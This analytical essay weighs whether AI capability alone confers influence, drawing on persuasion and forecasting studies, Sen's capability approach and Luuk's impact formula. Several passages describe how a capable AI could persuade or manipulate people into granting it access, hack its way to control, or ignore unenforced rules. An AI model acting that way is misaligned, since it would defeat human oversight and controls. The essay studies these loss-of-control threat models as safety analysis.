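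Scott Alexander replies to Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. He points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. He argues that self-driving took so long because AI systems need far more data than people do to learn the same thing. That is a weakness in the systems themselves, and a better design could remove it.

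Alexander also argues that cautious institutions won't determine the pace. The actors that matter most in his scenario are the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models. He suggests that once they have superintelligence, they could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape.

The two sides disagree partly because "external limits" covers different things. Alexander is probably right that slow learning is not a fixed limit. His reply doesn't address Kelly's examples, since persuasion can't make cells divide faster, although an agent can gain a great deal of power without discovering any new biology. Rules and permissions are the difficult case because they are outside the system but last only as long as people keep them in place, and a persuasive enough system might talk people out of them. Narayanan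 and Kapoor partly allow for this when they write that the limits on AI's power are "(and should be)" external, which makes their view a recommendation as well as a description. They also concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement.

Much therefore depends on how far AI can surpass people at tasks such as persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor think a person who uses AI is never less intelligent, in any useful sense, than the AI alone. *AI is not normal technology* objects that this is nearly true by definition, because Narayanan and Kapoor credit any improvement in AI to the human who uses it. The claim is informative only if the human adds something to what the AI can do alone. They accept that in chess a human working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to the machine's speed, which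 they think doesn't matter in most areas.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they think people are already close to the "irreducible error", the mistakes nobody can avoid because events are partly random. As one test, they predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

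Alexander agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Forecasting has improved several times since the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying it in the 1980s. Tetlock identified a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and later methods of combining forecasts did better still. Alexander says someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. He adds that evolution on the African savanna did nothing in particular to perfect human forecasting.

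Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never thought biology set the limit. They say that better polling lowers the irreducible error and that training helps people use the extra data. They claim that forecasting isn't like chess, where huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage, and that trained teams with fairly simple tools can already get almost all the achievable accuracy. This answers the objection about biology but not the one about the history of forecasting. Experts at each stage could have thought they were near the limit, and the next improvement would have proved them wrong. Only a comparison with AI can show whether today's experts are near it.

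### Testing the prediction about persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, had hours of live practice and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000.

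In the first two experiments, the AI systems shifted people's attitudes by 13.9 percentage points more than a control conversation did. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than the AI's. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. The coached debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In the third experiment, 19 canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, were 5.9 points behind the AI.

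The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

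None of this tests the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because people who change their minds in a survey give nothing up. The fourth experiment comes closer because it gave participants a choice about real money. They talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' effect of 6.6 pence.

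But a pound is very little to lose, and giving to charity isn't clearly against the giver's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test in which people could give up £20, noting that people often donate to charity voluntarily. By their standard, their prediction about persuasion remains untested, and it may stay untested because a proper test would have researchers try to talk people into seriously harming themselves. *AI is not normal technology* cites suicides linked to conversations with chatbots. Those cases involve serious harm, but they don't compare chatbots with trained human persuaders, and it's hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot.

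The experiments weaken the reasoning behind the prediction more than the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that human slowness rarely matters outside games like chess, but in these experiments it seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. However, when the AI was slowed down, it was no more persuasive than a coached debater, so there is little sign that it had found better ways to persuade than the best human persuaders know.

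The study does not establish how much influence this skill would bring. The researchers supplied the AI with an audience of people who had agreed to take part, and these people talked to it for a median of 14 minutes about attitudes or 10 minutes about donations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that outside a paid study, an AI may not get past the checks that control access to messaging systems, and that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

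Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could strengthen those who are already powerful, because they can best afford to use it, or the companies that build it, because they decide which positions their models argue for. It could also help small charities compete with richer rivals. An earlier study with nearly 77,000 British participants makes this last possibility more plausible. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), developers can fine-tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. If nearly everyone can get a persuasive system, it matters more who has a large audience and the money to keep reaching it.

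### Testing the prediction about forecasting

Forecasting is easier to test, because forecasters can state probabilities in advance and organisers can score them after the outcomes are known. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In May, *AI is not normal technology* put the remaining gap between AI and superforecasters at about 20%, and cited a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI would catch up by mid-2027.

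It seems to have happened about a year early. In July, the institute reported that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

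These results don't yet refute the prediction. Parity here means the analysis found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, which falls short of AI "meaningfully" outperforming people. The Cup covered varied events, including whether any American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development, so it wasn't purely a test of geopolitics. A contest with hundreds of entrants also differs from a match against a trained team with its own tools. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition games.

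Both sides would also expect AI systems to match people at some point. After that, the systems should level off if people are close to the irreducible error, and keep improving if Alexander is right. The next few years of scores should help to settle the question, provided that the human scores include those of teams with good tools.

As with persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation has fared worse than their prediction. They thought speed would give AI no decisive advantage in forecasting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes speed and capacity as AI's main advantage, though its author thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's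 travels.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which AI models and people predicted how much money live projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise. Teams that combined human and AI forecasts did no better than the best model on its own. This is some evidence against the idea that people working with AI will always outperform AI alone, though the tournament covered only crowdfunding.

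An agent that wants to change events needs more than ordinary forecasts, because it has to know what would happen if it acted one way rather than another. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. So parity on ordinary questions doesn't show that AI systems are equally good at choosing actions.

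Even an excellent forecast changes little unless someone acts on it. A shipowner who learns on Friday that a strike will close the harbour on Monday can reroute her fleet, but the same forecast is of little use to the village pianist. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts because they can move fast when they see a chance to make money, according to the Hürriyet Daily News article *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The forecasting company Mantic has also worked for the British government.

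Betting is the most direct way to turn forecasts into resources. One of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it isn't typical. It resembles Arbital's suggestion that a powerful AI could start from $1,000 and take over the stock market, though on a much smaller scale and with a person holding the account. Hindustan Times reports that an AI from another company, FutureSearch, had gained 6% since June on a portfolio that started at $100,000. Preseen's other founder expects AI systems to dominate such markets soon. They would then mostly bet against one another, and a system that forecast better than any human could still lose money to a rival that forecast slightly better.

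## The view that capability counts only in combination with other factors

People who hold this view think that in most cases of influence, skill, knowledge, tools and permission multiply one another, so what an agent gains from more skill depends on how much of the rest it has. For example, the Preseen founder who turned $35 into about $1.9 million needed an account at Kalshi as well as good forecasts. The forecasts would have earned nothing without the account, and someone who had an account but lacked those forecasts would probably have lost the $35 to other traders.

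If influence were skill times access, doubling the pianist's skill would double her influence in Vienna and add nothing in the village. The port official doesn't fit this rule, because he would keep nearly all his power if he became even worse at his job. A workable version of the view has to account for both cases.

### Bicycles and real freedoms

Amartya Sen developed the idea for a different purpose, to judge how well off people are. He objected to comparing people only by what they own, since two people can own the same thing and be able to do very different things with it. The usual example is a bicycle. It may allow a healthy owner who has learned to ride and lives on a paved road to take a job eight kilometres away. It is far less useful to someone who can't use her legs, someone who lives at the end of a sandy track, or a woman whose family won't let her ride.

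The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* calls such conditions *conversion factors* and divides them into personal, sociopolitical and environmental ones. They determine whether someone can turn a resource into a capability in Sen's sense, such as being able to cycle to work if she chooses.

Skill is one personal conversion factor among several. A riding lesson can change the life of someone who has a bicycle and a paved road, but it adds nothing for her cousin who lives on a sandy track. Paving the track helps the cousin only if she can ride. So how much real freedom a riding lesson brings depends on who takes it and where she lives.

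The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives separate names to the parts that Sen's term combines. *Unpacking functionings and capabilities, part 1* (Robeyns, 2014) describes Nussbaum's distinction between basic, internal and combined capabilities. Basic capabilities are a person's inborn faculties, and internal capabilities are the skills and traits she has developed from them. Combined capabilities are internal capabilities together with the external circumstances that let her use them. A journalist who could write a devastating article about her government, but would go to prison for publishing it, has the internal capability but lacks the combined one. The distinction between internal and combined capabilities is close to Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness.

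External circumstances can also change internal capabilities over time. After thirty years of imprisoning journalists, a country will have fewer people who know how to write such an article. People can change their circumstances too. The journalist might emigrate and publish from abroad, and the cousin might organise her neighbours to pave the track. How far a very skilled person could change her own conversion factors matters a great deal to the argument about capability and influence, but Sen and Nussbaum had less reason to ask this because they wanted to know what people are owed.

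### Affordances and permissions

AI researchers make a similar distinction when they decide what to test. A system's *affordances* are the resources and opportunities in its environment through which it can act, such as an email account or a budget. Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, separate what a system could do given any possible affordances from what it can do with those it has now. They also consider what it could eventually do by using its present affordances to acquire others. A system with a web browser but no email account can't send an email yet, but it may be able to sign up for an account. If capability is the main source of influence, a capable enough system could reach almost anything from almost any starting point.

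Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, apply the idea to the danger that people lose control of an AI system. They call a system's capabilities and propensities "intrinsic" factors, and its affordances, permissions and deployment context (what people use it for and where) "extrinsic" factors. Permissions govern how the system may use its affordances. If a company gives a system access to its bank account but only lets it read the balance, the system has an affordance, access to the account, but not permission to make payments.

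The playbook focuses on the extrinsic factors because researchers don't yet understand well how capabilities and propensities contribute to a loss of control. This reason is practical and doesn't show that capability matters less. For each affordance, Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible. For example, a browser that a system uses to compare prices may also let it fill in forms and send messages.

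Some proponents of this view expect capability and access to grow together. Companies and governments have economic and strategic reasons to give more capable systems more important work, with wider affordances and permissions to do it. Future systems might also manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. If influence is the product of capability and access, doubling both would quadruple it.

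The word "capability" can blur the distinction between a system's skill and its access. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, present a framework, developed partly at Singapore's government technology agency, that defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has, such as making payments or publishing official statements. A system therefore gains a capability when its operator connects it to a payment service, even though it becomes no better at any task. This means that their claim that systems with more capabilities are riskier is partly about access.

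### What an AI system cannot own, sign or enforce

Legal systems today generally treat AI as property or as a service, so an AI system can't own a house, hold shares in its own name, be a party to a contract or sue someone who cheats it. An operator can give a system an email account but not these rights. If the system orders a hundred chairs, the contract binds the person or company it acts for.

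Legal standing is a social conversion factor because it affects what people gain from their skill. In England in 1850, the law gave a married woman's earnings from running a shop to her husband, while an unmarried woman with the same skill and the same shop kept hers. The Married Women's Property Acts later let wives keep their earnings, without any change in their skill.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, includes part of this view in his description of an artificial agent. He counts a licence among an agent's capabilities and treats authority as a separate faculty. His example is a broker, who needs the competence to analyse a situation, the social aptitude to negotiate and the authority to execute transactions within set limits. If the broker gets better at analysis, those limits stay the same until somebody raises them.

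A lack of legal standing restricts what Lukes and Haglund call institutional power much more than it restricts brute power. A system that holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the coins even if no court considers it their owner. It may find people willing to work for coins without asking who is paying. But if one of them takes the money and disappears, the system can't ask a court for help. It has to rely on threats, on the worker's hope of being hired again, or on a human who will sign contracts and sue on its behalf.

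The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that, for the sake of human safety, the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. If humans and an AI with different goals can't make binding promises to each other, each side may do best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace. An AI that could keep what it earned and enforce its agreements could gain from trading with people over many years, and could lose those gains by fighting them.

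Such a reform would give AI systems more influence without making them more skilled. It would also make the earlier conversion argument easier to defend, because a capable system could lawfully build up a fortune. Trade keeps the peace only while each side expects to gain more from it than from attacking. In Gans's jungle, an AI that could easily overpower everyone would still gain more by taking everything, so the reform would probably work best for systems that are not yet that strong.

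### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses economics to describe how intelligence combines with other factors. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots helps little once it has run out of planes. Amodei proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

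He lists five factors that limit those returns. Kelly or Heninger and Johnson also described the first three: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data such as accelerator results, and systems too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. The fourth is constraints from humans, including laws, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change habits. The fifth is the laws of physics, which limit, for example, how many transistors fit on a chip.

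The human constraints differ from the others because an agent can choose to ignore them. Amodei expects an AI that shares human values to respect the law, but a hostile AI would obey only the rules people could enforce. How much these constraints limit an AI therefore depends on its goals as well as its situation.

Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence severely at first and less as time goes on, because an intelligent agent can find ways around many of them. It might invent a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals, or speed up the building of a larger particle accelerator. He thinks major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers.

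His evidence is that only a few people make these discoveries, and the same people often make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Scientists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The delay is good evidence that insight was scarce. The repeated successes are weaker evidence, because a scientist who makes one great discovery usually gets more money and better equipment and students, which help with the next.

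Amodei also assumes a system with a great deal of access. The "powerful AI" in his essay can use the internet, order materials, direct experiments and run as millions of copies. His predictions are about what such a system could do once people had given it this access, so we can learn little from them about a system with the same intelligence but none of the access.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into a mathematical model. A research project consists of many tasks, and the slow ones hold up the rest. Suppose that a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, and that machine tasks account for a third of the delay. If the machines became infinitely good at those tasks, that delay would vanish and the project would run 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could then spend the machine money on people, which would make the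 remaining tasks go 1.5 times as fast. Even with unlimited improvement in the machines, progress would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast. If AI did only half of the machine tasks, and microscopes, accelerators and other equipment did the rest, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

Progress speeds up far more if AI takes over tasks that people do now. With infinitely good machines, taking over a quarter of those tasks would make progress 4 times as fast, and taking over 90% would make it 225 times as fast.

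These figures depend on how much slow tasks hold up fast ones. Jones bases his assumption partly on an earlier study of hundreds of research fields, but that study compared teams of people, not machines. He also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

The model is good evidence that getting better at a fixed set of tasks brings limited returns. It is weaker evidence against the view that capability is the main source of influence, because learning to do new tasks is also a gain in capability. Defenders of that view could reply that a capable enough system would take over nearly all the human tasks, but even that system would have to wait for the accelerator.

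In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) makes a similar claim about whole economies. He argues that finance pays for the infrastructure that makes AI capability possible, and that capability makes higher productivity possible but doesn't guarantee it, because organisations also have to change how they work. He offers this as a framework for later research and doesn't test it.

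### Luuk's formula

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives the view its most explicit form. Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, divides an agent's impact into three parts:

impact = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*

*I* is intelligence, which Luuk defines as skill at picking hypotheses that will pass a test, relative to other agents with the same knowledge and computing power. *K* is relevant knowledge that the agent can act on. *C* is control, the set of actions that the agent's tools, permissions, physical access and authority allow. Each ranges from 0 to 1.

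The last term, *C*, covers what an agent can do with control alone. Luuk's example is a leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm. *KC* covers following known procedures, as a technician does with a manual, and *IKC* covers discovering something new and acting on it. The formula handles both cases that a simple product could not. The official has a large *C* and needs little else. The pianist in the village has no control over anything a piano could affect, so all three terms are zero.

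Luuk argues that intelligence counts only when multiplied by knowledge. Luuk's example is Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have arrived at relativity without algebraic notation, calculus and the experimental results that prompted the theory.

Suppose an agent has *I* = 0.5, *K* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.1. Its impact is 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.175. Increasing its intelligence, *I*, to the maximum of 1 raises its impact only to 0.20. Doubling its control, *C*, to 0.2 would instead raise its impact to 0.35, because every term doubles.

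The formula can also be written as *C*(1 + *K* + *IK*), which shows how little intelligence can add to an agent's impact. An agent with full knowledge and no intelligence has an impact of 2*C*, and a superintelligent agent with the same knowledge has an impact of 3*C*. Under this formula, even the most intelligent agent has at most 1.5 times the impact of an agent with no intelligence and the same knowledge and control.

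That result comes from giving the three terms equal weight, and Luuk offers no measurements to support equal weights. He says the sum is a way of keeping the different routes to impact apart, not a calibrated law. If discoveries mattered a hundred times as much as the formula assumes, the agent in the example would start at 2.65. Raising its intelligence to 1 would then give 5.15, almost as much as the 5.30 from doubling its control. An agent with no control has no impact under any choice of weights. The scales are arbitrary too, and nobody knows whether it is harder to double an agent's control from 0.1 than to double its intelligence from 0.5.

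The formula also includes impact the agent did not want, as Lukes and Haglund do in their accounts of power. An agent needs some knowledge to aim its control, so the last term contributes less to effective agency than the formula implies.

### Simulated research

Luuk uses the formula to examine fears of a "fast takeoff", in which a new superintelligence causes a catastrophe within minutes or weeks. In his analysis, such a system must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, then quickly use it to gain control of something dangerous and misuse it. He argues that getting the knowledge will often be slow, because experiments take time.

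Luuk's simulations test how much intelligence speeds up the search for knowledge. Each agent faces 100 real hypotheses, mixed in most scenarios with 300 or 900 useless ones, and can test some of them only after confirming others. At each step, it picks the best available hypothesis with a probability equal to its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. That probability is 0.9 for the agent he calls superintelligent and 0.1 for the one he calls regular. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones for both agents.

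In two scenarios, ten of the hypotheses on which many others depend also need authorisation, which makes them take 20 times as long to test in the digital case and 5 times as long in the physical case. The table gives the average time each agent took, over 100 runs, to find every improvement it could.

| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of knowledge in place, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
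| 70% of knowledge in place, 300 useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 10% of knowledge in place | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisations | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 10% of knowledge in place | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisations | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The speed-up depends on what share of the available hypotheses is useful. If half are useful, the superintelligent agent picks a useful one 95% of the time and the regular agent 55% of the time, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If 1 in 100 is useful, the figures are about 90% and 11%, and the superintelligent agent is 8.3 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the speed-up approaches a limit of 9 times.

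Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. Intelligence brings little speed-up on easy problems and a large one on hard problems, but mainly because the regular agent is slower on the hard ones. Adding 300 useless hypotheses raised the regular agent's time from 22 to 98 units and barely changed the superintelligent agent's. In physical research, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units.

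He also concludes that required authorisations slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital scenario, authorisations made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the regular agent 1.6 times as long. But the superintelligent agent's ratio was higher largely because it had so little other work to do. The authorisations added 41 units to its time and 56 to the regular agent's. Even with authorisations, the superintelligent agent finished sooner than the regular agent did without them.

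The same results partly support limiting intelligence, which Luuk gives lower priority. Replacing the superintelligent agent with the regular one in the digital scenario raised the time from 10.5 to 90.3 units, while adding authorisations raised it only to 51.5. Luuk argues that a deliberately weakened system would be less useful, that someone else could build a stronger one, and that limiting intelligence leaves the *KC* and *C* routes open. Those may be good reasons to prefer limits on control, but they don't come from the simulations.

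### What the model assumes

The 9-fold ceiling follows from defining intelligence as the probability of making the best choice. A probability can't exceed 1, so if one agent makes the best choice a tenth of the time, no other agent can make it more than ten times as often. Nobody has measured this probability for human scientists. If it were 0.009, which Luuk calls "naive", the ceiling would be 100, and the speed-up in the digital scenario without authorisations would be 54.5.

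François Chollet has defended the general idea that intelligence has a ceiling. In tweets that the blog Noahpinion quotes, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares improving it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, further work makes hardly any difference. But Chollet adds that machines will have other advantages, such as greater processing speed and unlimited memory, which Luuk's measure of intelligence leaves out.

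Luuk's agents also choose tests from a fixed list. They can't use one test to predict the result of another, or find a general principle that makes fifty tests unnecessary. Luuk acknowledges this but thinks it matters little, because an agent that always chose perfectly was only 2% to 12% faster than the superintelligent one. That comparison shows that better choosing would add little, but not how much an agent would gain by needing fewer tests, because the perfect chooser also had to run every useful test.

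Luuk calls the fixed time per test his model's "strongest structural commitment". If the perfect chooser in the physical scenario spent its first 300 units of time building an instrument that cut later tests from 100 units to 10, it would finish its roughly nine tests after about 390 units instead of about 900. Luuk accepts that better instruments could shorten tests in this way and that his simulation doesn't capture this, but he points out that building and checking them also takes time. Amodei gives such inventions much more weight. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology.

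The most important assumption for the wider argument is that control comes from outside the agent. In the worked example, raising intelligence from 0.5 to 1 left control at 0.1. People who think capability is the main source of influence would deny that control stays at 0.1. If the smarter agent could talk or hack its way to a control of 0.2, its impact would be 0.40 instead of 0.20, which is more than the 0.35 it would get from the extra control alone. Intelligence would then look like the best investment, even though the formula would be unchanged.

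Luuk's definitions make this easy to miss, because he counts hacking and persuasion that widen an agent's access as increases in control. The simulations don't settle the matter either, because their agents can't steal an authorisation and nobody refuses them one, so needing authorisation only delays them.

Luuk thinks a persuasive system could win over one employee, but that this won't be enough where a dangerous action needs a physical key or approval from two people through separate channels. He rejects the premise that every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would eventually find and use, and says this depends on how the particular system is built. He concedes that if the premise were true, controls would ultimately be futile and safety would depend on the AI's goals. He also accepts that his safeguards may fail where there is no physical barrier, as with financial transfers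 at machine speed.

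## Whether influence lies in the agent or in its situation

The port official's control depends on the captains as much as on him, because it consists largely of their willingness to wait outside the harbour. Yet Luuk's formula lists control beside intelligence and knowledge, as if all three were properties of the agent. Political theorists have long argued over how much of an agent's power belongs to the agent and how much to its surroundings. One of their main disputes is about resources such as money, votes and skill.

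### Whisky and the vehicle fallacy

Whisky has the power to intoxicate because it contains alcohol. Anthony Kenny called the alcohol the *vehicle* of that power. The vehicle and the power are different things, since a chemist can measure the alcohol in a bottle without knowing what it does to people. Morriss applied this distinction to politics. His *vehicle fallacy* is the mistake of confusing what gives an agent power with the power itself, as when someone counts a country's tanks and reports the total as its power.

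Skill is also a vehicle. The pianist's training lets her fill an evening with music when she has a piano, but she can't do this in the village, even though her training is the same there. People who infer an AI system's influence from its test scores alone, or from a list of its tools, commit the fallacy.

In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, Dowding replies that equating power with resources is not a fallacy if we measure the resources relative to what other people have. He gives the example of money. A bidder who brings £10,000 to an auction for a warehouse can outbid a sole rival who has £6,000, but not one who has £20,000. Doubling everyone's money would not change who wins, so we cannot judge her power in the auction room from her £10,000 alone.

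Relative amounts of money may not be enough to determine the bidder's power. Suppose there is a second rival with £6,000. If the rivals bid separately, both lose to her. If they pool their money, they have £12,000 and she loses, although nobody's wealth has changed. Dowding accepts such consequences and concludes that strategic considerations are part of the concept of power. To know how powerful the bidder is, we have to know whether her rivals would cooperate.

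The same is true of the whisky example. Dowding notes that people react differently to alcohol, and that a single drink may strongly affect an alcoholic. To predict how drunk someone will get, we need to know who is drinking as well as how strong the whisky is.

This reply makes the disagreement much smaller. Once we know what everyone has, who would cooperate with whom and what the rules allow, we can work out what the bidder can do, which is what Morriss means by ableness. His warning still applies to anyone who measures less than this, including nearly everyone who counts tanks or compares test scores.

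Other people's cooperation is especially hard to count as something an agent owns. Menge (2018), in *The role of power in social explanation*, points out that his boss can sack him only because the personnel department would stop paying him, security would keep him out of the building and IT would close his account. He then imagines a boss whose colleagues do this only because they like her and can't bear to see her sad. She can make people work late, but would lose that power if she became less lovable.

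Menge asks whether any general theory could explain power across many settings. Morriss thought none could, because the things that enable people to lift 50 pounds, speak German or get others to obey have almost nothing in common. Menge examines theories that base social power on force, on resources and on collective acceptance, and argues that none identifies a cause that works reliably across settings. He admits that another theory might succeed, but his argument is a good reason not to assume that someone with power in one setting would have it in another.

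The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that a group's influence over one kind of decision was no reason to expect it to influence other kinds, but Lukes thinks it is some reason. The answer probably depends on what *Power Analysis* (2010) calls *fungibility*, which is how freely one resource can replace another. Money is highly fungible. If the bidder loses the warehouse, she can spend her £10,000 on a boat. The official's authority is much less fungible, because the official can legally use it to close one harbour and do little else. Skills also vary in fungibility, with persuasion useful in far more settings than chess.

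Dowding's own definition of power separates the agent's position from other people's wishes. As Lukes and Haglund quote it, power is the probability that an agent gets what it wants, if it acts, across all possible worlds that differ from ours only in other people's preferences. By this definition, the committee member described earlier, whose two colleagues are equally likely to vote for or against her, has a power of 3/4 even when both oppose her.

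Lukes and Haglund object that the circumstances this definition holds constant may themselves result from someone's power. Dowding says that some groups fail to get what they want because they are hard to organise, even when nobody opposes them. Lukes and Haglund reply that workers in the United States find it hard to form unions partly because companies face only mild penalties for breaking labour law and can outlast workers in a dispute. If we take the difficulty of organising as given, we miss the power of the people who created it. The formal measures below have the same limitation, since each takes some part of the situation as given.

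### Measures that score the agent

Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, argues that most definitions of power are circular. Under these definitions, an agent has power if it *can* do something, but "can" just means "has the power to". Writing power as a formula may not remove the circularity, but the author has to decide what to hold fixed and what to vary.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, hold the agent fixed and vary everything around it. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent, in their formula, is a policy *π*, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment *μ* responds with observations and rewards, and the rewards add up to at most 1. The agent's score is

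Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

with the sum running over all environments that a computer could describe. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

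Legg and Hutter describe a game that shows why the score rewards learning. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. But the player might instead face two double-headed coins, and would then never win by always guessing one. A player who starts by guessing one, but switches to two after seeing ten double heads in a row, would win 990 of 1,000 rounds with the double-headed coins and lose almost nothing with the fair ones. If both environments count equally, the player who always guesses one wins 25% of rounds on average, and the player who learns wins about 75%.

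Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would score very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher because it would do at least slightly better than chance in almost every environment.

The score does not depend on which environment the agent is in. A pianist in a village with no piano gets the same score as her duplicate in Vienna. The value of *V* for that one environment measures how much of its aims an agent can achieve there. In a chess tournament, Deep Blue's value is much higher than the crude program's. An agent can therefore have a higher score than another but less effective agency in the situation they both face.

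One success also doesn't prove intelligence under this score. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note if you answer yes. Any intelligent person would have learned to say yes by the thirteenth note, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A person too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive by "dumb luck". A good policy is one that is likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if a bad policy sometimes does better.

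Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The choice of weights matters because someone who gave chess nearly all the weight would rank Deep Blue first. So even a measure of the agent alone depends on a judgement about which situations matter.

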